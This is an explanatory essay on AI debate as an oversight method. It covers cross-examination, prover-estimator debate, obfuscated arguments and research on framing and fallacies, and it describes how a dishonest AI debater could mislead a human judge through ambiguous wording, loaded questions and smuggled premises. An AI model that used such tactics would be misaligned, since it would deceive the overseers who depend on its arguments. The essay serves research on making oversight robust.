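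A verdict of "false" is awkward because, like any ordinary denial, it leaves the presupposition in place. A debater who argues that "The king is bald" is false seems to be saying that there is a king and that he has hair. Similarly, someone who argues that "The installer caused the failures" is false seems to be blaming someone else for them.

The team therefore had judges choose the better of two answers. In reply to "Is the king of France bald?", a debater can say that France has no king, which is a better answer than yes or no. Debaters can also propose their own answers to each other's sub-questions, so Bob could answer Alice's loaded question about wrong rankings by saying she hasn't shown that any were wrong. This format can expose premises in sub-questions, but it doesn't help when the organisers have assigned both main answers and both rest on the same mistake.

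Choosing the better answer also lets a judge penalise answers that are true but unhelpful. Filan, an Australian citizen who lives in the United States, suggested himself as an example. If someone who wants to know where he lives asks whether he is Australian, "yes" is true but misleading. An answer that mentions where he lives is better.

The drawback is that what counts as better depends on what the answer is for, and debaters can argue about that too. Barnes recalled a contest in which one team argued that the judge should favour its answer because this would make debating seem more fun and so benefit students. In the hospital debate, Alice could argue that "replace" is the better answer because it shows that the hospital values its patients' lives. A judge deciding only what is true could easily dismiss that argument.

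### Questioning a saved copy of a debater

Debaters could also mislead by using ambiguous words in statements that sounded true. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the water would spill over only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged, and the honest debater struggled to explain the switch in a few words.

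The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which takes advantage of the fact that software can be copied:

1. The system saves a copy of each debater as soon as the debater has made a statement.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know what has happened since, or which part of the argument is under attack.
3. If the copy answers consistently, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning.
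4. If the answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The rules allow the opponent to ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show.

Cross-examination can expose when a premise depends on a word changing its meaning. Bob could ask a saved copy of Alice whether "failing" means that the software has made mistakes this year or that it is too dangerous to use. Alice could easily defend the first claim, but it does not justify replacing the software. The second might, but she would need much stronger evidence for it.

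It can also expose the premise in Alice's argument about the ice, if Bob knows what to ask. He could ask whether all the missing volume had been under water. If her copy says yes, he can prove that answer wrong. If it says no, her conclusion no longer follows.

A dishonest debater could use the same procedure to ask loaded questions. Suppose Alice asks a saved copy of Bob whether the installer or the software's writer caused the failures, and it replies that neither did because nothing failed. Barnes and colleagues consider a dishonest debater who rejects both options in a question. They hope the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the reply to the judge as evidence of evasion. But Bob's reply is a corrective answer, and a judge who knows nothing about the software may not be able to tell it from evasion.

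Refusing to commit would have only a mild formal consequence for Bob. The researchers say a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to rely on it later, and Bob doesn't want to rely on failures he says never happened. The danger is that the judge will decide he is being evasive.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they give no figures. People can't be copied, so the researchers had to approximate cross-examination. In one version, if an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there, which required good faith on both sides. In another, which the researchers had not tested, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the question.

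In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long for anyone to read. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers also suspected that debaters might have no stable way to play, because the rules reward them for coordinating with some of their copies while staying unpredictable to other copies.

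Two more recent publications propose cross-examination, but neither reports a test of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true. The 2026 post on school debating recommends cross-examination partly because it gives debaters space to argue about the framing. The post's author discovered the OpenAI work only after publishing.

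### Asking what the question means

The last repair deals with the wording of the question. Debaters sometimes disagreed about what a physics puzzle meant or which simplifications it allowed, so the team appointed a question-definer. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and had seen other puzzles from the same set, but did not see the debate or the answer. Debaters could ask the question-definer what the wording meant and treat the reply as authoritative.

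Michael and colleagues recommend a related measure, letting judges ask the debaters for clarification. This helps a judge understand an argument, but a debater trying to win has a reason to define the question in its own favour, while the question-definer has no side to favour.

Bob could use this procedure before the hospital debate begins to ask whether he must assume that the software is failing or is free to dispute it. If he is free to dispute it, the judge knows that the word "failing" proves nothing. If he must assume it, the verdict applies only if the software is failing, and anyone who acts on the verdict needs to know this.

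The question-definer can say whether a premise is part of the question, but not whether it is true. And if neither debater notices the premise in "failing", nobody will ask the question-definer about it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

By August 2020 the team was ready to try its rules on outsiders. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters. Judges who had passed a screening test would have five minutes to assess the final round. The advertisement described this plan but gave no results. By the end of the year, the researchers had concluded that a different problem was more serious and that changing these rules would not solve it.

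An obfuscated argument is one that both sides may know is wrong although neither can find the mistake. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and a claim picked at random will almost certainly be true. The same thing happened in physics debates. Barnes, playing both sides of a puzzle about water pipes, was fairly sure that one argument was wrong because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not say which step failed. In the ice example, by contrast, Bob can say exactly what is wrong, but the mistake lies outside every claim on Alice's list. Meta-debate helps him because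 it lets him raise that mistake, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no specific mistake to raise. Barnes told Filan that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters could reliably produce obfuscated arguments, though she was pessimistic.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol that no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. It gives the two debaters different jobs:

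1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into sub-claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that sub-claim down in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. Alice gains points if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the same number.

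Suppose Alice makes 100 sub-claims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 99% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Her conclusion needs all 100, so it then has no chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She gains almost nothing, so she can't win by relying on a flaw that neither debater can find.

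The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails is much more fragile, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

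In the first test with trained models, Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that this was due to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, not just the models' size. But the models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the estimator was trained directly on correct labels from a stronger AI model instead of on the protocol's own scores. The result shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but not that it would fail with capable models.

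The protocol would not by itself protect Bob from a misleading framework, even if it worked perfectly. It gives both debaters a fixed rule for deriving a claim's answer from the answers to its sub-claims, and the guarantees assume that this rule is right. Suppose the rule wrongly derives a fall in the water level from the truth of Alice's three claims about volume. Bob knows the level stays the same, so he gives her conclusion a probability of 2%. If he then honestly rates each of her three claims at nearly 100%, the rule converts those ratings into near certainty that the level falls, and Alice gains points for the inconsistency. If he lowers his rating for one of the three, she takes that claim to the human judge, who finds it true.

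The meta-debate idea suggests solving this by requiring Alice to list a fourth sub-claim, that the water level falls if her other three are true. Bob could then rate that claim at 2% without disputing the other three. If Alice disputed his estimate, she would have to defend the step she had left unstated, and the debate would turn to whether the missing 40 cubic centimetres had ever been under water.

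## Whether an opposing frame cancels the first

In the ice debate, Bob could calculate that the missing 40 cubic centimetres had never been under water, and that settled whose approach was right. Many disputes about framing can't be settled by calculation. For instance, Bob can't refute the hospital question's emphasis on the danger of delay, because a death is possible. But he can offer a counter-frame, a rival emphasis, and hope that the two cancel out.

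Political scientists have run many experiments on whether an opposing frame cancels the first. Competition weakens frames considerably, but the researchers measured whether opinions moved, and almost never whether they moved towards the truth.

### Emphasis and equivalence

Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began "Given the importance of free speech", compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence".

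Equivalence framing describes the same fact in different words. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. Among people who instead read that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

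A judge can undo an equivalence frame with arithmetic. If Alice says that the triage software ranks one patient in fifty wrongly, Bob can reply that it ranks 98% correctly, and the judge can confirm that both figures describe the same record. Emphasis frames are harder to undo. When free speech and public safety are both at stake, a speaker who mentions only one relies on the unstated premise that it outweighs the other. That premise is contested, and no simple check will settle it because it is a judgement about values.

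Even equivalent wordings can give a listener information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie note that people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the level has fallen. A judge who hears "one patient in fifty wrongly" might similarly guess that the software is doing worse than it should. That guess is sensible if the speaker is neutral, but much less so if the speaker is Alice, who would choose the gloomier wording whatever the software's history. As in the fishbowl experiment on leading questions, the listener treats the choice of words as evidence about what the speaker knows.

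### Strong frames against weak ones

Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) reported the most influential test of competing frames. They noticed that most earlier experiments had shown each person a single frame, as if people heard from only one side in politics. Their experiments covered two policy issues and included students and other adults.

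One issue was a proposal to limit urban growth. Chong and Druckman first had a separate group of people rate how effective various arguments were, then picked a strong and a weak frame for each side:

| | Strong frame | Weak frame |
|---|---|---|
| For the proposal | It would protect open space. | It would build stronger communities. |
| Against the proposal | It would have economic costs. | Voters lack the competence to take part in such complicated decisions. |

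Some participants saw one frame, some saw the same frame twice, and others saw different mixtures of frames from the two sides. A control group saw none. Everyone then said how much they supported the proposal, so the researchers could compare each group's opinions with the control group's.

Strong frames shifted opinion when they appeared alone, and weak ones generally didn't. When two strong frames opposed each other, they largely cancelled out, leaving average opinion near that of the control group. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinion moved in the strong frame's direction, even if the weak frame was repeated. Weak frames sometimes pushed people towards the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's quality matters more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of frames but doesn't eliminate it.

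Repetition had little effect, which is reassuring because a debater can't win just by saying "failing" ten times. But "quality" here means only that other people had found the frame effective. Chong and Druckman didn't rate the frames for truth or relevance, and they warned in a review article the same year that a strong frame need not be a good argument and can rest on exaggeration or on a lie that appeals to people's fears.

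Later research suggests some of what makes a frame strong. Kevin Arceneaux's *Cognitive Biases and the Strength of Political Arguments* (2012) found that arguments which made people afraid of losing something were more persuasive, even when a counter-argument accompanied them. Lene Aarøe's *Investigating Frame Strength* (2011) compared frames built around one person's story with frames built around general facts. The stories were stronger when they provoked intense emotion, and the facts were stronger when people felt little or no emotion.

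Both findings are bad for Bob. Alice's frame is about a patient who might die, which is a loss and easily becomes a story. Bob can say that staff make more mistakes in their first weeks with an unfamiliar screen. His point may matter more for patient safety, but it is a general fact about error rates. He would probably do better to describe one patient whom a confused nurse sent to the wrong queue. That would be honest if such cases happen, but the judge would then be comparing sad stories rather than the risks.

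### Hearing the same fact both ways

Druckman had already studied equivalence frames in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave people problems like the disease problem. Some saw only one wording, some saw one wording and then the opposite one, and some discussed the problem in small groups before deciding.

Seeing the opposite wording greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it. Discussion did the same in groups whose members had started from different wordings, but it helped less when everyone had started from the same wording. Two debaters who both adopt the question's wording are like a group of the second kind, and they may argue at length without the judge ever hearing the problem described another way.

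Query theory, from psychology, may explain how the other description might help. It holds that people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why should the hospital act now?" and "Why should it wait?" They easily think of reasons in answer to the first question, and doing so makes it harder to think of reasons for the other side. A frame works partly by determining which question they ask first.

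If so, asking people to consider the neglected side first should weaken the frame. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) pooled the experiments and found that changing the order of the questions cut the frame's effect on choices from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. Each estimate came from about 1,700 people.

Those experiments had no opponent. If a judge can get much of the benefit from being told to first list reasons for the other answer, a judge in a consultancy can do the same. To measure what an opponent adds against frames, researchers should therefore compare debate with consultancy plus this instruction. However, a judge who knows little about hospital software may not be able to think of many reasons, and Bob's role is to supply them.

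### Timing and repetition

People following a real policy dispute may hear one side weeks before the other. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the time between opposing messages. Messages that people received together neutralised each other, as before. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

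People who evaluated each message carefully as it arrived, by contrast, formed an opinion early, remembered it and gave more weight to what they had heard first. In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman went on to study when a later frame can undo the effect of an earlier one. They found that repeating the first frame could strengthen people's opinions enough to resist the counter-frame, while people with weaker opinions remained open to it.

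Repetition within a single session did little for a weak frame, but it could entrench an effective one before people heard the opposing frame. The people who evaluated carefully were also the ones who kept their first opinion. Debate organisers want judges who evaluate carefully, but such judges may hold on to a false premise they hear early.

An AI debate usually fits into one sitting, so the judge will still remember Alice's opening speech when Bob replies. Opposing frames cancelled best under similar conditions. The risk comes from frames the judge met before the debate. If the judge has read for months that the software is failing, Bob's counter-frame comes after many repetitions of the first. The judge also sees the debate's question before either speech and may reread it several times.

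Organisers could ask judges not to form a view until they have read both opening speeches. This is easier under the OpenAI rules that have both debaters write their openings at the same time, but neither measure removes an opinion the judge held before the debate.

### How much of the effect survives

The result of a single experiment depends on which issue and frames the researchers chose. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. The average effect on attitudes was d = 0.41, but fell to d = 0.18 when people also encountered a competing frame.

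The statistic *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare studies that used different scales:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

If people rate a policy on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, an effect of 0.41 is a difference of about 0.6 points, and an effect of 0.18 is about 0.3 points. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

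If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the first group would give the higher rating 61% of the time with an effect of 0.41 and 55% of the time with an effect of 0.18.

The average effect was therefore less than half as large when frames competed. Competition may not have caused the whole reduction, because the experiments with competing frames may also have used different issues, frames or participants. An average of 0.18 can also combine very different cases. If two equally strong frames cancel completely and a strong frame easily beats a weak one, the average will be small even though people who saw the unequal frames changed their opinions a lot.

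Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour, and they conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe. The result for behaviour gives little reason to expect debate judges to resist framing. Voting or giving money takes effort, but a judge only has to state an opinion, and frames had the most influence on stated opinions.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Valence framing is equivalence framing that describes an outcome positively or negatively, as lives saved or lives lost. When each person saw only one wording, the effect was d = 0.50, though the researchers found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out null ones. Framing thus shifts moral judgements at least as much as political attitudes.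 This matters for questions such as whether a hospital should minimise errors or deaths, where the contested premise is a moral one.

Publication bias probably inflates other estimates as well. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on framing climate change and found that few had publicly available data. They also surveyed framing researchers, whose answers suggested that null results were typically published only alongside significant ones.

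Fesenfeld and colleagues then reanalysed ten studies that had reported different framing effects for supporters of different parties. Supporters of two parties may also differ in age, education or religion, and any of these could explain why a frame affects them differently. When the reanalysis accounted for such alternatives, the party differences often disappeared. This literature is therefore not a reliable basis for using judges' politics to identify those who are immune to a frame.

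### When cancelling out helps a judge

This evidence is encouraging for supporters of debate, because a debater's frame is opposed, unlike a consultant's, and framing effects are much smaller when a frame is opposed. In a broad review of linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others.

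Debate may do better than the experiments imply. Participants in framing studies usually read two messages side by side, and neither message answers the other. In a debate, Bob can explain why the possibility of a death doesn't show that replacement is safer, and ask Alice to compare the risks of both options. The judge also knows that Alice is partisan, which may weaken the effect of her frame. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman found that frames changed people's opinions when they came from a credible source, but not when the source lacked credibility.

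Cancelling a frame only returns a judge to the view they would have held without it. For political scientists, that is a good result. Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both the free-speech frame and the violence frame tended to choose the position that fitted their own values, which is roughly what citizens in a democracy should do. But a debate judge is supposed to find the right answer to a question that is too hard to answer alone. If the judge would have been guessing without either frame, they will still be guessing when the two cancel perfectly.

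To calculate the effect of unequal opposing frames, suppose that 60% of judges would choose the right answer on the evidence alone, and that their leanings follow a bell curve. Each frame shifts every judge's leaning towards its own side by some number of standard deviations, and the net shift is the difference between the two.

| Frames that the judges hear | Judges who choose the right answer |
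|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Dishonest frame only (0.6) | 36% |
| Dishonest frame (0.6) and weak honest frame (0.2) | 44% |
| Dishonest frame (0.6) and equally strong honest frame (0.6) | 60% |

In the third row, the opponent raises accuracy from 36% to 44%, but the judges would have done much better if nobody had framed the question. An experiment that compared only debate with consultancy would show the improvement but not the remaining loss from framing. The model also favors the honest side by assuming that a weak frame helps a little, whereas Chong and Druckman found that it can backfire.

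Not every shift that a frame causes is an error. Someone who had never considered the risk of violence at a rally may change their mind because they have learned something. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If they are right, some of the effect that remains when frames compete may be sound learning. Bob's remark about mistakes with unfamiliar screens ought to change the judge's mind if it is true and important. We can't tell from a *d* of 0.18 whether a judge has learned something or been misled.

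Competition would favour the truth only if honest frames were stronger on average than dishonest ones. Irving and colleagues make a similar claim about lies, that telling one is harder than refuting it. The framing experiments can't show whether honest frames are stronger, because their issues had no agreed right answer and the researchers sorted frames by rated effectiveness. A debater trained to win would also look for effective frames, whichever side it was on.

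Researchers could test the claim with questions whose answers they know. They would write several frames for the right answer and several for the wrong one, and have a separate group rate how effective each is. They would then pair every frame for the right answer with every frame for the wrong one, and include a control group that sees only the evidence. The ratings would show whether the right answer tends to have stronger frames. The debates in which the wrong answer has the stronger frame would show whether the honest debater can still win by explaining what that frame leaves out.

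## How well people recognise fallacies

Explaining what a frame leaves out helps Bob only if the judge sees the omission as a fault. A fallacy is a bad move in an argument that can pass for a good one, and smuggling in a premise is one of many kinds. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam spent more than a decade asking ordinary people to judge such moves. They found that people dislike obvious fallacies but are much less sure about those that resemble legitimate moves.

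### Ratings of obvious fallacies

The Amsterdam group works within pragma-dialectics, which counts any move that breaks one of its rules as a fallacy. Between 1995 and 2008 the group ran about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy to find out whether ordinary people accept these rules. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last remark from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2011, *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*).

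In one dialogue, someone says that a Ford simply drives better, and the other person replies that the speaker knows nothing about cars. For comparison, participants also rated remarks that broke no rule. In one, a scientist says he has always done honest research, and the other person replies that the scientist has twice been caught tampering with results. Both replies are personal attacks, but the second gives a good reason to doubt what the scientist said.

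| Last remark in the dialogue | Fallacy | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the other person directly | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Threatens physical harm | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Shifts the burden of proof to the other person | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Treats a claim as proved because nobody has disproved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeals to popular opinion | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Attacks the speaker's knowledge or character | 2.91 | 5.29 |
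| Presents the speaker's own position as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Draws a false analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Predicts a slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Accuses the critic of the same fault | 4.45 | 5.29 |

People rated threats as the worst move. They tolerated "you too", the last move in the table, perhaps because we expect people to practise what they preach. But they rated it as unreasonable in scientific discussions.

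Repeat experiments in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia found the same pattern, with average ratings between 2.99 and 3.51 for personal attacks and between 4.88 and 5.24 for sound remarks. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, reports that the group also tested whether rudeness explained the low ratings and found that it didn't.

People did not reliably distinguish a sound argument that rejects a claim because it implies something untrue from a fallacious one that rejects the claim because it implies something undesirable. The two received average ratings of 3.92 and 4.39, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is a bad sign for debate, and it matters more than the low ratings for threats, which are a good sign, because the fallacious argument has almost the same structure as the sound one, with the fault in a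 single premise.

### The rules the experiments left out

Pragma-dialectics has ten rules, and van Eemeren and Garssen list the four that the experiments tested. Under these four rules, people must let each other state and question positions, defend their own positions when asked, use suitable kinds of argument correctly, and draw only the conclusions that the discussion supports.

Three of the untested rules cover most smuggled premises. One forbids presenting a disputed claim as an agreed starting point, which is what a loaded question does. Another forbids speakers from disowning premises they left unstated. The third forbids confusing or ambiguous wording. None of the 24 fallacies was a loaded question, a false dilemma or a circular argument.

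A few of the tested fallacies are similar to framings that smuggle in a contested premise. A false analogy relies on the unstated premise that two cases are alike in the way that matters, and an appeal to popularity relies on the premise that most people are right. Participants rated both as unreasonable, but the experimenters had chosen clear examples and told people which remark to judge. A debate judge who reads about "failing triage software" isn't told to examine the word "failing".

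Smuggling in a contested premise can be compared to the fallacy of calling one's own position self-evident. Saying "Obviously the software is failing" draws attention to the missing evidence, whereas saying "its failing software" treats the claim as equally obvious without saying so. The 3.04 in the table is for the explicit kind of remark, and there is no rating for the implicit kind.

### Fallacies in disguise

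People consistently dislike fallacies, yet speakers keep using them and audiences often don't object. The Amsterdam group argues that this happens because speakers make their fallacies look like legitimate moves. In one experiment, 56 secondary-school pupils expected their friends and relatives to judge fallacies much as they did themselves. A speaker who shares that expectation has good reason to disguise a fallacy, because they expect listeners to disapprove of an open one.

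A personal attack is easy to disguise because some personal attacks are fair. If Bob asks the judge to trust him as an expert on emergency medicine, Alice may question his expertise. If he has only cited the software's error logs, his expertise is irrelevant, but the same challenge from Alice will still sound like a check on his credentials. Van Eemeren and Garssen report two experiments in which personal attacks seemed much less unreasonable when they looked like responses to someone posing as an authority.

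In an example Garssen gives from Dutch television, a journalist said that a famous lawyer had acted immorally in his choice of clients. The lawyer called the journalist a "quizmaster" who knew nothing about such matters. The journalist had never claimed legal expertise, so the lawyer had no such claim to test. Neither the interviewer nor other commentators pointed out that the lawyer had gone too far.

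Threats can pass as advice. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015), 93 secondary-school students rated 42 dialogues. In one open threat, an employee who wants a promotion tells his boss that he knows about the boss's creative tax returns. In one disguised threat, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, saying it would be a nuisance to find another lead. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new dialogues and 128 older students.

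A third disguise uses ambiguous wording. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, studied arguments that a claim must be false because believing it would do harm. One speaker says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an unfair advantage in job applications. The harm is a reason not to talk as if men were more rational, but it doesn't show whether they are. The phrase "cannot be seen as" can mean either "should not be treated as" or "is not", which lets the speaker move from the first meaning to the second.

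| | Open fallacy | Disguised fallacy | Sound argument of similar form | Share of the gap closed by the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, 93 students | 2.81 | 4.39 | 5.74 | 54% |
| Threats, 128 students | 2.74 | 3.76 | 5.58 | 36% |
| Appeals to consequences, 31 adults | 2.10 | 3.13 | 5.58 | 30% |

The last column shows how far the disguise moved a fallacy's rating towards that of a sound argument. No disguised fallacy was rated as highly as a sound one. Disguised personal attacks and threats scored near the neutral point, and van Eemeren and colleagues suggest that appearing modestly reasonable is probably enough for a speaker to get away with the fallacy. A 2026 article, *For your own good*, reports that an experiment in China confirmed the result for threats.

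Some of the difference between open and disguised fallacies may come from their subject matter. The sample dialogues from the experiment concern different quarrels, and blackmail over taxes is nastier than pressure over a costume. A neutral rating may also be the right response to an ambiguous remark, since the stage manager might be giving good advice. A cleaner test would have worded the same threat both ways in the same quarrel, as the researchers do when they explain their idea with neighbours arguing about a barking dog.

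The disguised cases are still a better guide to AI debate than the open ones. If judges reliably punish open threats and insults, training on their verdicts will teach debaters to avoid them. But it won't discourage fallacies that judges don't notice, and may reward them. A smuggled premise is also disguised, because "its failing software" looks like an ordinary way of referring to the software.

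### Disliking a move, naming it and resisting it

A judge may dislike a fallacy, be able to say what is wrong with it, or keep it from changing their beliefs, and these three reactions are easy to confuse. Participants in the main Amsterdam project rated remarks as reasonable or unreasonable. They did not have to find a fallacy themselves, and Garssen says the project was not about recognising fallacies. The ratings also did not show whether a remark had persuaded the participants. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels describe the hypotheses they tested as preliminary conditions for research on what makes arguments effective.

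Other experiments measured the other two abilities:

| Experiment | What participants did | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam dialogues | Rated how reasonable a remark was | Disliking |
| Roozenbeek's training video | Rated whether a post contained a false dichotomy | Naming |
| Montreal reasoning problems | Drew a conclusion from an incomplete pair of options | Resisting |
| Mock rape trial of 1990 | Rated a witness after a presumptuous question | Resisting |
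| Swann's recorded interviews | Described the questions, then rated the woman who answered them | Naming and resisting |

People can recognise a fallacy and still be swayed by it, as Swann's students were by slanted questions that they themselves called biased. People can also resist a fallacy without being able to name it. A nurse who has used the triage software for years might ignore the word "failing" because she knows the software works, even if she has never heard of presuppositions.

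Bob needs the judge to accept his objection, and a judge who dislikes Alice's move or can name it may be more likely to do so. But the premise must also not influence the verdict, and only the third ability ensures this. High scores for disliking fallacies are therefore weak evidence that a judge will decide correctly.

### What training can do

Training seems to improve people's ability to name fallacies more than their ability to resist them. The video that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested helped people spot a false dichotomy about twice as much as it helped them tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. Such videos are a form of inoculation, which explains a misleading technique, or shows people a weakened example of it, before they encounter it in actual use.

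Inoculation can also protect beliefs. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker gave people messages that explained a misleading technique before they read misinformation about climate change, and the messages neutralised the misinformation's effect. This test measures resistance more directly than asking people to pick out a fallacy. However, the messages described the same technique that people were about to meet, and organisers of a debate can't be sure which technique Alice will use.

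How long the protection lasts seems to depend on practice. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, 2021) compared people who played Bad News, a game in which players try out misinformation techniques, with people who played Tetris. When the researchers tested people regularly, the Bad News players kept their advantage for at least three months. Without regular tests, their advantage was no longer statistically significant after two months. Debate organisers could retrain judges before each session, so this fading matters less to them than to a school or a government.

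A more serious drawback is that training can make people more suspicious. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and concluded that the games made players readier to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from false. A debate judge trained in this way might reject both Alice's smuggled premise and Bob's honest objection. Training should therefore include fair arguments that resemble fallacies, and organisers should count how often judges reject them.

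Longer courses have modest effects. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from studies of teaching critical thinking, which includes analysing arguments, and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who took such a course would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The average covers many skills besides recognising fallacies, so the gain in that skill alone could be larger or smaller.

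Choosing intelligent judges may not help much either. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, found that people's tendency to favour their existing opinions when weighing evidence has very little to do with intelligence. An intelligent judge who already thinks the software is failing may be as likely as anyone to accept the word without objecting. Knowledge of the subject looks more useful, as it was for readers of the Nazca story, but judges in an AI debate will often lack it.

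### When a textbook fallacy is good evidence

All of this assumes that a judge who finds a fallacy persuasive has made a mistake. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford dispute this for many textbook fallacies. Their 2006 paper, *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treats an argument as evidence that should raise or lower the probability of its conclusion. The size of that change depends on the argument's content, so two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength.

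The argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument because we have no reliable test for ghosts. But "This drug is safe, because no tests have found side effects" can be a good one if the tests were thorough, since thorough tests would probably have found any side effects.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) give an everyday example in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* The organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". You learn almost nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation, but if everybody has, you can expect Smith to be there.

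Slippery slope arguments also vary in strength. Hahn and Oaksford compare two arguments against legalising cannabis, that it would increase heroin use and that it would increase listening to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the heroin argument would be far stronger, because heroin use does more harm. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they extend this approach to several of the classic fallacies.

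Even a personal attack can count as evidence. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes researchers' arguments that a speaker's characteristics have evidential value in many circumstances. A judge can reasonably trust Alice less because she is rewarded for winning.

In pragma-dialectics, too, a move can be fair in one setting and fallacious in another. Hahn and colleagues object that its rules can't explain why one argument from ignorance is stronger than another in the same kind of discussion. Their own approach addresses the strength of arguments rather than procedure, and Hahn and Oaksford say that people need rules of procedure as well. Threatening an opponent into silence is wrong under both approaches, because the judge may never hear the best argument.

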